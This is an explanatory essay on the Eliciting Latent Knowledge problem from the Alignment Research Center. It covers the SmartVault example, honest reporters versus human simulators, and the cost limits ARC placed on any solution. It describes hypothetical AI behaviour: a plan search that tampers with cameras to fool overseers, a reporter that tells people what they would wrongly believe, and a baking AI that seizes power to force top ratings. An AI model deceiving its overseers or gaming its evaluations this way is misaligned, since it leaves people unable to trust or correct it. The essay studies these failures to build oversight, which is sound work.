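# What it would cost to align AI by training it against honest reports of what it knows

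## What is an honest reporter, and how would it be used to align an AI?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. An AI model often relies on facts that never appear in its output, which researchers call its latent knowledge. Solving ELK means finding a way to train a model to report these facts honestly when asked, even when no human can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group that Paul Christiano founded.

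An honest reporter would help developers oversee AI systems whose plans they cannot follow. Developers could train this component to answer questions truthfully, question it during training about what the AI does, and keep only the behaviour whose consequences it reports to be acceptable. This takes computation and may reduce the AI's performance, so a developer competing with others might prefer not to do it.

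### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem using an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its sensors and actuators work in combinations too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them while the owner watches the room through a camera.

That AI is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage the camera would record next. People judge from such forecasts whether the diamond seems safe, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The AI then searches through many action sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

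But this procedure rewards footage of a safe diamond, whether or not the diamond is safe. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal get the same score if they look the same on camera. Where deceiving a camera is easier than stopping a skilled thief, the search will tend to find plans that deceive the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a popular retelling, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI may be able to catch the thief, but the observers see a diamond and give a good rating, so further training makes the AI more likely to help the next thief do the same.

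The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues consider a sensible precaution. They do not want to depend on it, because a capable enough search might defeat any set of sensors, and the owner would be in a permanent contest with the vault's security system. One careful developer would also achieve little by avoiding such systems, because someone else has a strong incentive to use them if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results works very well. A remedy that made the vault far more expensive to run would leave that incentive in place.

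### What a reporter adds

The search might find a plan that exploits a property of transistors, unknown to any human, to corrupt the camera system's memory under conditions that look harmless. The diamond leaves the building, but the footage still shows it on its pedestal. A person who studies the actions and watches the footage finds nothing wrong. But the predictor forecast that footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without representing the corruption somewhere in its computation.

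ARC proposes attaching a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. In a neural network, this could be a second "head", an extra output branch that shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and can reject the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand transistors.

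ARC restricts the task to questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows what happened. It calls this narrow elicitation. In the discussion under the announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, Ajeya Cotra explains that people may be unable to understand how a diamond was stolen, as long as they can understand that it is gone. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that if AI systems keep people alive, healthy and free to grow wiser, people can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves. They only sketch this argument, and it assumes that "are these people safe?" stays an easy question to interpret in any future worth choosing.

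ARC's work does not formally define what a model "knows" and relies on clear cases instead. With the corrupted camera, the forecast's accuracy depends on a feature of the predictor's computation that tracks the corruption. The predictor can also use words such as "diamond" and "room" as people do. If its reporter still answers that the diamond is in the room, ARC counts that as an unambiguous failure.

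### Why training on easy questions does not settle the matter

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with cases that people can judge. When a weak AI operates the vault, people can easily spot any tampering it attempts, so they can label the right answer to each question. The developer adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels, then hopes that it will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can understand.

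Two very different reporters would pass this training. An honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might represent what occupies every point in space, while a human thinks only of places such as "inside the SmartVault" or "out of the country". The honest reporter searches the points for the diamond and gives the human name for where it is. A human simulator uses almost none of this information. It works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the forecast footage, and gives that as its answer.

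Asked whether the diamond is in the room, the two would answer as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault traps the thief | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The plan corrupts the camera's memory and the diamond goes | Diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

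People can correctly label the trapped thief and the open theft, so both can go into the training data, but they would mislabel the corrupted camera because it fools them. Training favors reporters with lower loss, a measure of how far their answers fall from the labels. If every label is right, the honest reporter and the human simulator have the same loss, so training doesn't favor either one. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

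In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into theorems. They represent the training environment as a diagram of causes and effects in which the evaluator observes some variables and can only guess at others. They consider ideally capable agents, which choose the best available policy however the environment shifts. If the evaluator makes mistakes of a learnable kind during training, every such agent becomes a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. Their example is a model that learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Even if all the labels are right, the model could have learned to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct. The two differ only on code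 with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

The proofs assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the difficulty arises even if the model does not think in an alien way. But the theorem about error-free labels shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. It also applies only to training methods that do not distinguish between models that perform equally well. It would not cover a method that examined the model's internals and selected a reporter based on how it computes its answers.

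Researchers disagree about which reporter would emerge in practice. Christiano writes in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that a large share of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to get sufficiently capable models to report their beliefs honestly. The argument for this is that the model has already formed a picture of the situation and may easily learn to put that picture into words. But it may just as naturally learn to predict what people would say, especially if its task already involves predicting people. Such a model can reuse what it has already learned, whereas honest translation may require it to learn something new.

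Better training data helps, though not enough for the worst case. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the vault, think up ways to fool other people, and label the results using inside knowledge. Training would then penalize a reporter that imitated an ordinary observer, because it would get answers wrong. But a reporter that reasoned as well as anyone could with human concepts would still answer correctly, because it would recognize every trick the operator could invent. That reporter would miss the attack on the camera's memory, which relies on physics no human has learned.

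Another proposal is to reward simpler reporters, since translating what the predictor knows seems simpler than simulating a human. This works only if the predictor's concepts are fairly close to human ones. If the predictor is large enough and different enough from a human, translation becomes more complicated than simulation.

### The three-step scheme and its costs

Suppose, then, that someone finds a training method that does yield an honest reporter. In the SmartVault, the owner would use it to reject individual plans. The same idea extends to training a policy, the system that chooses actions. Developers score a policy after each episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, and training strengthens whatever scored well. With a reporter, the process would run like this:

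1. The developer trains a reporter that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about it honestly. The cost is extra training, beyond what the model needs to do its job.
2. The developer questions the reporter about training episodes: whether the sensors still show what is really there, for example, or whether anyone has come to harm. The cost is extra computation per episode, which the developer could limit by questioning only a sample.
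3. The developer rewards only behaviour whose consequences the reporter can vouch for, and training weeds out the rest. The cost is the plans given up, some of which would have worked well.

The reporter supplies facts, but people still have to decide which facts make an outcome acceptable. Christiano and colleagues outline an approach in which a person with AI assistance scores predicted futures by fairly mundane criteria, such as whether humans are safe and whether important choices remain open to them.

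They also acknowledge that a policy could behave well in every training episode, pass every question about those episodes, and then act catastrophically once deployed. They believe the techniques needed for ELK would probably help here too, since both problems require a way to favour an honest system over a different one with the same loss. If those techniques didn't help, the developer would need a separate safeguard, and its cost would add to the other three.

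### The alignment tax

Researchers call the combined burden the alignment tax, meaning the extra expense, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Alignment Tax*, markovial points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developers' time, computation and performance as well as money. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the maximum, alignment would destroy all of the system's performance, and a developer would have to choose between an unaligned AI and none. Between these extremes, either developers accept the tax or researchers find ways to reduce it.

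ARC measures the tax against the unaligned benchmark, the system that a developer would build with the same resources if it ignored alignment. Christiano and colleagues specify the benchmark by a model architecture, a loss function and an algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce the loss. For the SmartVault, the benchmark is the same predictor and search without a reporter. ARC defines the ELK problem so that a solution must stay close to the benchmark in both computation and performance.

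The benchmark can score highly without having done anything useful. The ELK report gives the deliberately silly example of Cakey, an AI that learns by baking cakes and having people rate how delicious they are out of ten. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey seizes power and forces people to give every cake a ten. An aligned baker would score lower, but its owners would lose nothing they wanted unless it also had to give up good recipes because its reporter could not confirm that they were harmless.

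### A solution that nobody has yet

Nobody has solved ELK in the worst case, which would take a training method that works however the model thinks internally. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a contest announcement that followed the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for proposals, and an entrant could win without solving the problem by proposing a strategy that ARC could defeat only with a new counterexample.

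Recent work has not solved the problem. Friedl and colleagues say they offer no solution, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training models under varying qualities of oversight, still describes the problem in terms of direct translators and human simulators. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks' computations produce their behaviour. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

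Ordinary training may still produce honest reporters for the models that developers actually build. ARC has always said that its counterexamples may or may not come up in practice. But a reporter that happens to work on today's models may not work in the worst case, and one that does may cost a different amount. Researchers can measure what existing tools cost to train and run, but they can only estimate the cost of a full solution because none exists.

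## What did ARC require a solution to cost?

ARC set a limit on the cost of solving ELK before anyone had a solution. Its competitiveness requirement keeps the cost of getting honest answers out of a model close to that of the unaligned benchmark. Using those answers to align an AI adds a further cost, which ARC's formal conditions cover in much less detail.

### How the requirement developed

Christiano argued for such a limit years before the ELK report. In February 2017 he wrote that he was most interested in alignment methods that were secure, competitive and scalable. He meant that a secure method should work even in the least convenient circumstances, and that a scalable one should keep working as the underlying learning becomes much more powerful.

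Christiano introduced competitiveness by observing that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much a developer has to sacrifice for safety. Ideally, the developer would sacrifice nothing, and aligned AI would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. He broke this ideal into three parts. Aligning a system should not take extra engineering work in each field where people use it, require much more data or computation, or force developers to use or avoid particular techniques.

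A method can fail the last part without adding any computation. Suppose an alignment method works only on AI that plans using a search that people can inspect. If AI without such a search turns out to be much more capable, developers who use the method will fall behind.

Competitiveness also depends on scalability. If a method stops working whenever models improve, researchers have to keep repairing it, and the developer pays for their time. Christiano would accept this if the repairs cost little compared with the work of making AI more capable, but he thought people could easily be too optimistic in advance about how the two costs would compare.

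In March 2018 Christiano made the comparison more concrete by describing a particular AI that might be unaligned and whose parts were much like the SmartVault's. He treated this AI as a benchmark because aligned systems would have to compete with it. He argued that the further they fell short of it, the more pressure everyone would face to give up on aligned AI and risk using unaligned AI.

By working from one algorithm, he could identify where it might go wrong, look for a safer variant of each part, and compare the variant's cost with the original's. He thought his own research had a chance of producing an AI that was nearly as good as the benchmark and did nothing terrible, if researchers could solve several open problems without adding much overhead.

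### The three cost conditions

In the main text of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it uses only a small amount more computation than training the benchmark. They state the problem more exactly in an appendix, where a solution has to supply a modified model and a way to train it. The modified model takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as the benchmark, but can then answer a question in ordinary language. The most important condition is honesty, which means the model must not give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one. The other three conditions limit the cost.

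First, training a solution must take a similar amount of computation to training the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark takes a million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one processor working for one hour). A solution that takes 1.1 million would probably count as similar, but one that takes three million would not. The total has to stay close to a million whether the developer trains the whole system at once or trains the benchmark first and then adjusts it to answer questions.

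The finished model must also run in about the same time as the benchmark. Suppose the SmartVault has 1,000 seconds to choose a plan, and the benchmark predictor needs 10 seconds to forecast the result of each one. The vault can then compare 100 plans. With a modified predictor that needs 11 seconds, it can compare 90, and the difference is unlikely to matter much. With one that needs 100 seconds, it can compare only ten, and the best of ten plans will usually be worse than the best of a hundred.

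The remaining condition is that the modified model's loss must be similar to the benchmark's when nobody asks it a question. Loss measures how far a predictor's forecasts are from what the camera later records, so learning to answer questions must not make the model worse at forecasting. Even a small difference in loss can matter. Suppose the benchmark's loss is 2.00 and the modified model's is 2.06, which is 3% higher. If developers have to double the training computation to lower the loss by 3%, the modified model forecasts only as well as a benchmark trained with half the computation.

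Christiano and colleagues give no figures for "similar", so developers could disagree about whether a real system meets the conditions. They say the problem statement carries over almost word for word to other kinds of system, so the conditions apply widely. The benchmark could be a model that labels images, or a policy that learns by trial and error and has no separate predictor.

ARC adds in a footnote that the extra cost would ideally grow sublinearly, meaning more slowly than the benchmark's cost. The table compares an extra cost that stays at 10% with one that grows as the square root of the benchmark's cost, which is only an example of sublinear growth.

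| Cost of training the benchmark | Extra cost at a constant 10% | Extra cost growing as the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) |

With sublinear growth, the developers of the largest models would spend the smallest share of their budget on honest answers. Christiano's 2017 definition of success required the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and running overhead to fall towards zero as AI systems became more powerful. The ELK report treats this as a hope rather than a requirement, so a solution with a small constant overhead would still qualify.

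### The 10% figure

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) came closest to giving a number in the discussion under its prize announcement. They had objected that one proposal, making the predictor think in human concepts, could make it less capable. A participant asked why the same objection did not apply to every other proposal, since any method that steers training away from an easy human simulator and towards a more demanding honest reporter would seem to add cost too.

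Mark Xu, apparently, replied that it matters which part of the system the added cost falls on. ARC generally imagines that the developer trains the predictor just as they would train the benchmark, then adds a reporter. Training the reporter would hopefully cost far less, perhaps about 10% as much as training the predictor, so a better training method that doubled the reporter's cost would raise it to only 20% of the predictor's.

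Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10, for a total of 110. Doubling the reporter's compute would raise the total to 120, an increase of about 9%, while doubling the predictor's would raise it to 210. A researcher looking for a way to favor honest reporters can therefore use much more compute on the reporter with little effect on the total, provided the reporter needs far less than the predictor to begin with.

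The 10% in the reply is a hope, with no measurement or derivation behind it. The figure is also for the wrong kind of reporter, since it assumes that training the human simulator costs 10% as much as training the predictor. The 20% is for an unspecified method that costs twice as much, and the reply doesn't show that doubling the cost would be enough to get an honest reporter.

In another exchange about the report, Christiano gave a reason to think that the reporter's size might at least stay in proportion to the predictor's. An extremely complex predictor may need an extremely complex honest reporter, but the reporter could still be small by comparison, say 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, and grow with it. ARC counts a fact as known only if the predictor uses it to lower its loss, so the reporter has to translate only the parts of the predictor that help lower the loss. Christiano saw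 some hope that the reporter's complexity could exceed that of those parts by no more than a term that depends on how people understand the world.

If he is right, the reporter's complexity cannot grow far beyond the predictor's. But the bound would allow a reporter about as complex as the predictor, which is far from 10%. Complexity also differs from training cost, because a simple reporter can take a lot of training to find if training keeps settling on other reporters that give the same answers on the training data.

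Training an honest reporter could also add to the computation needed each time the system runs. Christiano and colleagues consider a predictor that does some learning of its own on every input. An honest reporter might then have to work out what this inner learner knows, which amounts to solving ELK again for each input. They argue that this would not slow the system much if ELK is competitive, because the predictor already does the inner learning. If a reporter adds 10% to the computation needed for learning, it adds about 10% here too. But if it doubles that computation, the inner learning also takes about twice as much whenever the system has to answer a question of this kind.

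### Why ARC set the limit so low

Christiano's main argument is that a careful company can decide to pay for alignment but cannot make its rivals do the same. If alignment is expensive, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. A government could require every developer in its country to pay, though Christiano expected even this to be hard to enforce. A country that held back its AI industry might then fall behind a less cautious one, so governments would need an international agreement. He thought society would be willing to pay something for alignment, but a higher price would make that agreement harder to reach.

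Christiano and colleagues apply this argument to a deliberately pessimistic case. They assume that AI systems can quickly build broad and extremely useful pictures of the world that no human understands, and they want to remove the economic incentive to take risks even then. They mention, but set aside, the hope that developers will need incomprehensible models only for narrow, well-defined jobs, which might be easier to make safe.

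Xu argues in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies* that competitiveness matters a lot even if competitive pressure is only moderate, because the gaps in efficiency could be much more than tenfold. He compares a developer who has only support vector machines, an older way of learning from data, with one who has stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks. A company with ten times the budget can make up for a tenfold gap, but it could not build a modern language model out of support vector machines on any realistic budget.

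Christiano also had a more practical reason to want a strict standard. Researchers can often tell that a method is uncompetitive, but not by how much. A method that forbids some technique, for example, will be only slightly less competitive if the technique turns out to be useless, but far less competitive if it becomes essential. Christiano thought researchers could too easily decide that such a method would probably be fine, and be wrong. This may also explain why the reply about the 10% figure treats competitiveness mainly as a ban on changing the predictor's training. The formal conditions do allow such changes, as long as the loss and the computation stay similar. But nobody can say in advance how much changing the predictor's way of thinking would hurt competitiveness in a much more powerful model.

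An objection to such a strict standard is that good outcomes may not require it. Researchers might spend years without meeting it or proving it impossible, while a cheaper, less certain method would have worked on the AI that people actually built. ARC's researchers accept part of this objection. In the discussion of the prize, they said that a method with a modest cost might work in practice if developers agreed not to take the riskier approach, but that ARC was not looking for that kind of solution.

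Christiano had replied to the general objection in 2017. He saw no fundamental obstacle to meeting the standard, and thought researchers had a significant chance of meeting it or coming very close. If there was an obstacle, he wanted to understand it in detail, so that people could direct research better and build institutions to cope with whatever AI alignment could not provide.

These are good reasons for ARC to aim for a very cheap solution, but they do not show that developers would refuse a more expensive one. A method could fail ARC's requirement while raising training cost by little more than 20%, far short of the gap that Xu describes. Whether developers would pay for such a method depends on how they behave, which ARC's definition does not specify.

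### The costs that the conditions leave out

The year before the ELK report, Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which judged each proposal partly by its training competitiveness and its performance competitiveness. A proposal lacks training competitiveness if rivals can produce advanced AI much more cheaply or quickly in some other way. Performance competitiveness concerns whether the finished AI would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. The paper treats doing nothing as quite safe but unacceptable as a proposal, much like Christiano's spreadsheet.

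ELK's conditions limit training computation, which is a cost of the first kind, and running time and loss, which are costs of the second. They do not limit how much more expensive training becomes when the reporter is questioned, which is also a cost of the first kind, or how much usefulness the finished product can lose when plans are rejected, which is a cost of the second.

| Cost | Do the ELK conditions limit it? | Kind of competitiveness, in the terms of Hubinger |
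|---|---|---|
| Training the reporter | Yes, through training computation | Training |
| Slower forecasts | Yes, through running time | Performance |
| Less accurate forecasts | Yes, through loss | Performance |
| Questioning the reporter about episodes | No limit on the number of questions | Training |
| Rejecting plans | No | Performance |

In 2018 Christiano compared one complete AI system with another, so his comparison would have counted all five. The ELK conditions are narrower because ELK is only one part of ARC's plan for aligning AI. Christiano and colleagues expect to combine a solution with other methods, including imitative generalization, a proposed way to learn knowledge in a form people can use. They treat the competitiveness of imitative generalization as an open question and describe the whole plan as rough.

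The running-time condition most naturally covers a run in which the model answers one question, so a single answer should take little computation. But overseers may need many answers. Christiano and colleagues list several ways footage of safe and happy people could mislead, and an overseer would want to rule out each one. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people might be automata, or actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons.

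Suppose each question adds 1% to the cost of an episode. One question is easily within the limit, but two hundred would triple its cost, even though every answer met ARC's conditions.

ARC's sketch of how to guide a powerful AI would use a great many answers. A person asks about possible versions of themselves a day from now, learning, for example, that one of them missed a meal, and chooses the version they would most trust to make decisions. That future self chooses another, and after many such choices the AI acts on the judgment of the last person in the chain. ARC suggests that AI assistants could debate each choice, which would take additional computation. ARC expects the AI to predict much of this by shortcuts instead of working through every possible world in detail. It offers the procedure only as an illustration and does not estimate the resources it would need.

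The loss condition also doesn't account for rejected plans, because it measures only how well the model forecasts. Suppose the search finds a plan with a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe, but the reporter cannot confirm that the plan won't hurt anyone. The owner rejects it and uses the best plan that the reporter can confirm is harmless, which has a 90% chance. The predictor's loss doesn't change, but the owner is ten times as likely to lose the diamond. If the rejected plan was harmless, the nine-point drop in the chance of keeping the diamond safe is part of the alignment tax.

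Christiano has described a similar choice, in which an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it turns out well, or refuse it because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them. With an honest reporter, they could ask whether the accelerator will hurt anyone, but they would still have to refuse any design the reporter could not give a clear answer about.

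## Which solutions does the cost limit rule out, and would ELK be easy without it?

ARC's cost limit rules out the most direct way to get true answers, which is to teach people everything the predictor knows. If people understood the SmartVault as well as its AI does, they could label every training case correctly, and even a reporter that imitated them would tell the truth. AI assistants might be able to teach them this much, but perhaps only with far more computation than it took to train the predictor. Without the limit, a developer could try this, though Christiano doubts it would work.

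### How AI assistants could improve the labels

A trusted person who operates the vault can stage and label only the tricks that a human could invent. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider giving this operator AI assistants that speed up science, by which they mean everything people do to understand the world better, such as reading, weighing arguments and running experiments. With enough help, the operator might learn that repeatedly reading one part of the camera's memory corrupts the data stored next to it. The operator could then stage this attack and label it as tampering. A reporter that relied only on what people had known at the start would mislabel the attack, and training would penalize it.

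The assistants could themselves mislead people. Researchers have proposed several ways to train trustworthy ones, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Christiano and colleagues assume that some method of this kind works, because Christiano thinks the worst difficulties would remain even if it did.

### Why gradient descent may be cheaper than science

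Developers train a predictor by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to lower the loss. Nobody has to understand these adjustments, whereas people doing science adopt only changes they understand. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to gain the same knowledge for the same effort. Either could take less effort for a given kind of knowledge, so an assistant able to teach people everything the predictor knows might take far more computation to train than the predictor.

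Under ARC's cost limit, people have to stop learning when the budget runs out. Suppose training the predictor takes a million chip-hours, teaching people everything it knows would take 20 million, and the developer's budget is 100,000. Suppose also that the predictor knows 100 ways to corrupt the footage, and that people know 60 of them at the start and 90 when the budget runs out.

The operator can stage all 90 and label them correctly. But a reporter can match those labels by predicting what a well-taught person would conclude, and it would answer that the diamond is safe in the other ten cases. The vault's search could then choose one of those ten undetected. Spending twice as much might reduce the ten to five, but the method would still fail if the search could find one of the five.

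Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference in cost with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that could explain, step by step, why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would cost significantly more to train. Biologists might then get their best results from large networks trained on biological data, while understanding nothing about those networks except that their predictions are good.

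The AI researcher Yann LeCun supports part of this in LeCun and Manyika (2026), a conversation about AI and science in the journal *Daedalus*. He says machine learning can produce systems that may explain nothing, yet predict accurately enough and much faster than traditional models built from underlying mechanisms. But he is comparing how fast the two kinds of model run, so his remark does not show how much more it would cost to train a system that could explain its predictions to people.

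ARC's researchers test ideas in an imaginary game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it would fail. Here the builder could reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues accept this as a legitimate move but don't see how the builder would prove it. Whenever the builder asked whether people could learn some fact by a particular route, the breaker could say no, and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers.

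The builder would also have to show that people could learn the facts within the budget. In its prize announcement, the Alignment Research Center wrote that it expects people could eventually understand what the predictor knows, given enough time or AI help, but not within the budget. Proving that people can eventually learn any fact would therefore not refute the counterexample.

The gap in resources needed probably varies by subject. If a predictor had found a deeper theory of physics, Christiano and colleagues think learning it through science might well take fewer resources, because people could trace how the new objects make up the familiar ones. They worry much more about knowledge without such a structure, such as a huge set of correlations that predict well but that nobody has words for.

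### Imitative generalization

If gradient descent is the more efficient way to learn, people could use it to improve their own understanding. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method for this, called imitative generalization. A computer searches through possible changes to people's beliefs about the world. For each change, a model predicts the forecasts a person with AI assistants would make after adopting it. The search keeps the change that leads to the most accurate forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

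Suppose the candidate notes include "reading this part of the memory repeatedly corrupts the data next to it" and "the camera fails on Tuesdays". Someone who believed the note about memory would forecast the footage correctly in 95 of 100 recorded cases, compared with 60 for someone who believed the note about Tuesdays. The search keeps the note about memory, and nobody has to run the experiments that would normally lead to it. ARC hopes such a search could find the best understanding that can be reached with the computation it takes to train the benchmark. The operator would then use this understanding to stage attacks and label them.

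The method works only if people can still connect their new knowledge with diamonds. Christiano and colleagues represent what a person or a predictor knows as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They hope the search will add variables for transistors and leave the variables for "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search rewards accurate forecasts of footage, and the most accurate network may have no variable for diamonds. A person who followed its rules could forecast every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. The network might also keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it stands for, which could be worse because people might not notice.

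Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving people the program that runs the universe. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules themselves, but by watching the program run, they might work out in a few years which parts of it correspond to things they know. The right match might seem obvious once someone found it. But ARC wants a procedure by which people could recognize the right match for any network, and looking for one leads back to the original problem. If researchers simply train a reporter to do the matching, they may get a human simulator again.

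Imitative generalization might also exceed the cost limit. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's prize, one participant suggested that a model might find it harder to match human reasoning than to learn to predict the world directly. Christiano and colleagues have a similar doubt, that putting knowledge into a form people can use may take more resources than building it directly into an AI. Even if the method needed no extra resources, mismatched concepts could still make it fail.

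### Making the predictor think in human concepts

Another participant in the Alignment Research Center's discussion proposed preventing the mismatch by rewarding the predictor during training for using concepts that people share. In a deliberately cartoonish version, a model would score higher the more easily researchers could find things they recognized inside it, such as neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors. The developer could then train the predictor hard without its concepts drifting from human ones.

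An ARC researcher replied that the counterexample about gradient descent and science also applies to this proposal, because the network that predicts best may be one nobody can understand. ARC thought this kind of method might work if developers coordinated, but was not looking for such methods.

Another ARC researcher saw a problem unrelated to cost. If the developer rewards interesting neurons, training will produce neurons that look interesting, whether or not the model uses them to predict anything. The reward has to tie the recognizable concepts to the computation that produces the forecasts, and ARC had no candidate definition that would do this. Better tools for interpreting neural networks might supply one, but then those tools would solve most of the problem.

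Competing in the worst case would take even more, because the developer would have to show that for every incomprehensible model there is a comprehensible one that performs as well. The researcher thought the only way to argue this was to give a method for turning any model into a comprehensible one with the same behaviour and similar complexity.

### The case for accepting a worse predictor

A developer could reasonably use this kind of method even if it made the predictor somewhat worse. Christiano and colleagues think large language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, and if so, a reward for human concepts might make the predictor only slightly worse. ARC also has no finished solution, so a developer who rejects an imperfect method because it weakens the predictor may end up using none.

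The cost limit might also be temporary. According to Christiano and colleagues, some people who are optimistic about alignment expect to manage for a while with weaker AI systems, trained by methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces people can understand. Those systems might then help align stronger ones. If so, a safe method has to stay within the cost limit only until they do.

Suppose using human concepts raised the cost of training an equally accurate predictor by 30%. If every developer paid the extra cost, none would fall behind, but a developer that refused could train an equally accurate predictor for about 23% less. The argument for accepting the extra cost weakens as it grows, and nobody in the exchange estimated how large it would be.

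ARC doesn't want to depend on this plan because it could fail suddenly. A method that works only while AI cannot outsmart people might stop working soon after AI becomes superhuman in important fields, leaving little time to develop another. Christiano and colleagues expect a worst-case solution to help most if AI advances quickly or people coordinate badly.

This is a good reason to look for such a solution, but it doesn't count against using imperfect methods in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues say they would use them if someone gave them a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters, treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering, and push debate and similar methods as far as they could.

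### ELK with no cost limit

A participant in the prize discussion asked the Alignment Research Center whether it considered "ELK-unlimited", meaning ELK with no restriction on computation, solved. The participant suspected that it was still open, since most of the counterexamples that came to mind did not rely heavily on limited computation. The ELK report's counterexample to teaching people with AI assistants does depend on limited computation, which is a reason to think that ELK-unlimited might be solved.

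Christiano also guessed that teaching people would fail, at least without a lot more work, though he found it less obvious why and said the counterexamples get weirder. One problem is that even with unlimited computation, the developer would have a limited number of labelled cases, and ARC had no scheme for collecting them. A model could do well on all of those cases and then behave badly in a situation they did not cover.

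Christiano was also unsure that people would ever work out all the science, even with unlimited time. He was thinking of HCH, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The copies might never find the idea they needed, however long they thought. He thought a guarantee that they would eventually figure everything out came fairly close to a solution to ELK.

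Even if HCH worked well, Christiano expected that "internal consequentialists" (reasoning inside the system that pursues its own goals) would probably overtake it. Suppose such reasoning can learn a fact with one unit of computation, while people need a hundred. It could then stay ahead of the people trying to oversee it, however much computation is available in total. Christiano was not sure how to deal with this without some form of competitiveness, perhaps a weaker one than ARC asks for. If he is right, a method has to be fairly efficient to be safe, even when no rival developer exists.

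Christiano called these objections a bit of a mess and said he would like crisper counterexamples. They are much less developed than the failures in the ELK report, so unlimited teaching might still succeed. He also doubted that ELK would be a natural problem to study on its own if cost did not matter. A developer who relied on a vastly scaled-up version of human thought to solve ELK would probably have to solve the rest of alignment along the way.

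### Predicting what people would predict

Someone else in the Alignment Research Center's discussion asked for an example of a strategy that solves ELK and fails only because it makes the AI much less capable. Researchers often find it easier to improve an inefficient solution than to find a first one, so even an impractical example would give them somewhere to start.

Christiano suggested training the model to predict what people would predict, instead of what will actually happen. In the SmartVault, it would learn from people's forecasts of the footage rather than from the footage itself, so training would not reward it for learning about a property of transistors that people have never discovered. The search could not favor a plan for using this property to corrupt the camera, because the model would forecast nothing unusual from it. A human simulator is more dangerous because it answers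 as a person would while the predictor it is attached to uses information that people lack.

For the same reason, the vault would have no defence against a thief who did know about the transistors. Science and debate could improve people's forecasts, and the model would improve with them, but its ability would still be limited by what people and their assistants could work out. If they could learn to stop 95% of thieves and the benchmark could stop 99%, a developer could not gain the last four points by using more computation.

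For AI beyond this level, Christiano knew of no easy way to solve ELK, even by giving up a lot of capability. He also knew of no method whose only fault was that it took an enormous amount of computation. He guessed that anyone who found one would be most of the way to a solution. A method that cost a hundred times as much as the benchmark would be useless in a race, but researchers could work on making it cheaper, and governments or developers could at least discuss sharing the expense.

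### How much of the difficulty comes from cost

ARC rejects AI-assisted teaching because of its cost. Cost also helps define the cases ARC finds hard, in which the predictor knows facts that people cannot learn within the budget. With a larger budget, people could learn more of these facts, and perhaps all of them.

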